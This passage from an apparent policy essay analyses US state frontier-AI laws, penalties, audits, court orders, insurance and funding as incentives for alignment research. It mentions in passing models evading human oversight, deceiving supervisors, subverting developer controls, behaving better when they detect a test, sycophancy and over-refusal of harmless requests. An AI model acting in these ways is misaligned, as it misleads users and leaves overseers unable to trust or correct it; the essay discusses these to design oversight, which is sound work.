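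All three laws cover companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and they place the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to prevent one. The framework must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and must normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

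A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. These laws therefore don't cover the case of the man with the sleeping tablets.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
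|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Maximum penalty for each later violation | $1m | $3m | $3m |

The state attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or if it makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Illinois adds a penalty for skipping the audit. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for injured people to sue, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

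A fine for breaking a developer's own framework can reward work that a filter doesn't replace. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for willingness to deceive its supervisors, and to find out why any model fails before releasing it. If it releases a failing model without finding out why, it risks a fine even if nobody gets hurt. But the developer writes the framework itself, so the cheapest way to avoid fines is to promise little. It would be very hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to investigate "where appropriate". New York asks for a description "in detail", which may leave less room for vague promises.

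The penalties are also tiny. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. At that rate, the company takes in New York's $1 million maximum fine for a first violation in about ten minutes. A one-day launch delay would cost OpenAI more than the fine if it reduced that day's revenue by just 1%.

Legislators had considered much larger sums. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's amendments to the RAISE Act cut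 its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The California amendments also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. Under all three laws, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer would probably have to report a similar attack only if its model had used deception to subvert the developer's own controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers therefore don't have to report many of the near misses from which a regulator could learn most about a model's dispositions.

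A published framework may matter more in an ordinary lawsuit than under the law that required it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that even voluntary standards already have some legal force in America, because courts decide what care a company owed by asking what was reasonable. For example, guidance from the US standards institute NIST suggests having a plan to halt development of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. If a developer had no such plan and its model then injured people, the victims could cite the guidance as evidence of negligence, and their damages could far exceed $1 million. They would still have to show that a plan would have prevented the injury.

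These three laws mostly avoid a common objection to rules about process, which is that they freeze methods that are still immature. The laws don't prescribe any particular test, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which may encourage some copying. The objection would be much stronger against a law that named a particular training method or benchmark, since developers would have to keep using it after a better one appeared.

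### Who checks the plan?

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, and gets access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit requirement as a move away from self-reported compliance, similar to the audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act.

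The audit could catch a developer that runs a respected deception test and ignores the results, much as some hospitals bought security software and didn't use it. But the auditor only has to check whether the developer complied with the law and has proper internal controls, so a company whose framework relied entirely on filters could pass every year.

The developer also chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. An experiment with factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, suggests that this incentive affects what auditors report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 that auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had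 others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the US government to license and oversee the organisations that audit large AI developers. Auditors that were too lenient could lose their licence. Virginia has passed a law, SB 384, that requires state officials to study a similar arrangement.

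### Orders that specify the work

A court order can require alignment work directly, so the developer can't save money by skipping it. Facebook's 2019 privacy order similarly required the company to review its products, and Meta's settlement over teenagers requires some research and design changes. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 earlier orders and settlements, including cases about tobacco, opioids, privacy and policing. They conclude that damages alone are unlikely to make social media or chatbots much safer, especially when the company can easily afford them. Some of them work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing chatbot companies, so they aren't neutral about how such cases should end.

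Several of their proposals would give a developer more reason to look for causes:

- An independent monitor could inspect internal records, interview staff and supervise audits.
- The company would have to keep measuring the harm at issue in the case, and record why it rejected safer designs.
- It couldn't pay staff for results that conflict with the order. Opioid settlements, for example, ended bonuses for selling more of the drugs.

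Chapman and colleagues report that companies are cutting internal research into the harms of their products because plaintiffs use it in court. Damages make this problem worse. The measurement requirement addresses it, because a company ordered to measure how often its chatbot encourages self-harm can't protect itself by avoiding the research. Chapman and colleagues think attorneys general and regulators are better suited than private plaintiffs to supervising these measurements, because the supervision takes years.

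In the sleeping tablets case, a court could order the developer to measure sycophancy on subjects the lawsuit didn't mention, such as investments, and report the results each year. A filter for questions about pills wouldn't change those results. The developer could still choose a very narrow definition of sycophancy, so the monitor would need to help define it.

Outsiders may struggle to tell good alignment research from paperwork. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that governance orders can become "box-checking exercises", and that monitors have had uneven results with police departments. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that operators could satisfy formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts about safety. If an order only required a developer to spend $50 million on alignment research,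 the developer could easily comply by funding weak research. A monitor can avoid having to judge the research by measuring the model's behaviour instead.

### Penalties based on unseen tests

A regulator could go further and base the penalty on the model's performance on questions the developer has never seen. The test would have to count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful replies. Chapman and colleagues make a similar point about age checks, where a company that measures only how many children get in can improve its score by shutting out adults.

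Suppose a developer pays $10 million for each percentage point of harmful replies on the unseen test and $5 million for each percentage point of harmless requests its chatbot refuses.

| Developer's response | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 10% | 4% | $120m |
| Add a crude filter for subjects that drew complaints | 9% | 10% | $140m |
| Refuse anything sensitive | 1% | 60% | $310m |
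| Correct the cause through training | 4% | 4% | $60m |

The crude filter would stop most of the complaints, but under this rule it would increase the penalty by $20 million. Even a filter that refused no additional legitimate questions would save only $10 million, while correcting the cause would save $60 million. These results depend on the two prices, so a regulator would have to decide how many refusals of nurses' legitimate questions are as bad as one dangerous answer. For outputs that could kill thousands of people, the regulator should accept far more over-refusal.

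A broad enough filter might do as well on the test as a better-trained model. That would be good for users, but it wouldn't help when a company runs the model internally without the filter, or when somebody steals the model. The regulator could therefore base part of the penalty on a test of the model with its filters switched off.

Parts of this design already exist. The Dutch order against Grok bases its penalty on what the chatbot can still produce, and China's entry exam limits wrongful refusals. But Chinese developers have to prepare their own question banks, so the exam is a poor test of how a model handles unexpected questions.

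Developers would have a strong incentive to find out what was on the test. Models might also behave better when they detect a test, even if nobody at the company intended it. Volkswagen deliberately installed software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. European regulators have since added tests on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be to score a random sample of real conversations, from users who had consented, alongside the test questions.

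### A lower penalty for finding the cause

A regulator can make it less risky for a developer to investigate its own model by reducing the penalty if the developer reports a fault and corrects its cause.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has had a policy like this since 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it promptly and prevents it from recurring can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. Toffel and Short found in 2011 that companies that reported violations voluntarily and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and pollute less.

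The discount can make an investigation worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $2 million investigation into dangerously agreeable medical advice lost the developer an expected $7 million, because finding a fault would add $30 million to the cost of its existing lawsuits. If the $30 million were instead a regulator's penalty, with 75% taken off for reporting and correcting the fault, finding one would add only $7.5 million, and the developer would gain an expected $4.25 million by investigating.

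The regulator would have to decide what counts as correcting the cause. A developer might blame one bad batch of training data, delete it and claim the discount. The environmental agency normally expects a correction within 60 days, which is long enough to build a filter but probably not to fix sycophancy. For AI, the regulator could give a small discount for the report and the rest a year or two later, if the model had also improved on unseen questions about other subjects.

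Leniency may seem to excuse harm, and a developer might release a risky model early because it expected a reduced penalty later. The environmental policy limits this by excluding repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm. An AI regulator could do the same, and should not reduce the compensation owed to victims. Keeping compensation intact protects victims, but it also leaves the developer with a reason to fear what an investigation would reveal to victims' lawyers.

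The three state laws are already fairly lenient towards developers that report incidents. They penalise a developer for concealing a critical incident but not for the incident itself, and they exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The exemption makes the reports less useful to lawyers looking for cases, but also to independent researchers. None of the laws reduces the penalty for a developer that explains why its model misbehaved.

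### Compulsory insurance

If the state required developers to insure against harm from their models, a safer developer could start saving money before any accident. Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of cover, and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 1 in 200 a year. The premium would be at least $50 million. If alignment research halved the risk and the insurer could see that it had, the developer would save $25 million a year.

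If the insurer can't see the improvement from alignment research, the premium stays at $50 million and the research saves the developer nothing. Shavell has shown that compulsory insurance can then make things worse, because the insurer pays for accidents that the developer would otherwise have paid for. Insurers have very few large AI claims to learn from, so they would probably base premiums on things they can easily check, such as filters, audits and certificates. Better tests of models' dispositions would therefore make insurance a better incentive for alignment work.

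Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Since 1957, American law has required reactor owners to carry insurance and has capped the industry's liability for an accident. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident could do. They suggest that a similar arrangement, with certification by a federal body, could encourage AI developers to adopt stricter safety standards, but it would also relieve developers of responsibility for the largest disasters, where alignment matters most.

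A more promising feature is that reactor owners must all contribute if an accident exceeds one plant's own insurance, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects and grades every plant, and an industry-owned insurer has used the grades to set premiums. If AI developers had to share the cost of each other's accidents, a developer that discovered a better training method would have a reason to give it to its rivals. But there are only a handful of leading developers, so one disaster could bankrupt them all.

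### Paying for the research instead

Governments could also pay for alignment research directly. This would support shared research that companies have too little reason to fund themselves, and researchers wouldn't have to wait for someone to be harmed and sue.

A tax credit is simple, but it may have little effect where it is most needed. In the earlier example of a $100 million research programme, the developer already had a good filter, so the research was worth only $19.2 million to it. A 20% credit would reduce the cost to $80 million, and the developer would still not fund the research. Where over-refusal made the same research worth $111 million, the developer would have paid for it anyway and would keep the $20 million. A company could also claim the credit for work on filters by calling it alignment research, and tax inspectors are probably less able than AI regulators to challenge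 that claim.

Grants to universities and independent groups avoid much of this, and governments can require the researchers to publish. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, with grants of up to £1 million. But independent researchers often lack access to the most advanced models, and a grant gives developers no reason to adopt the researchers' findings. Liability can give them a reason once a method is public and affordable.

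The penalties themselves could provide the money. Chapman and colleagues note that the 1998 settlement with American tobacco companies paid for research into diseases caused by smoking, and an AI settlement could fund independent alignment research in the same way. The state laws' current maximum fines would raise very little for this, because a $1 million fine wouldn't quite cover one of the British institute's largest grants.
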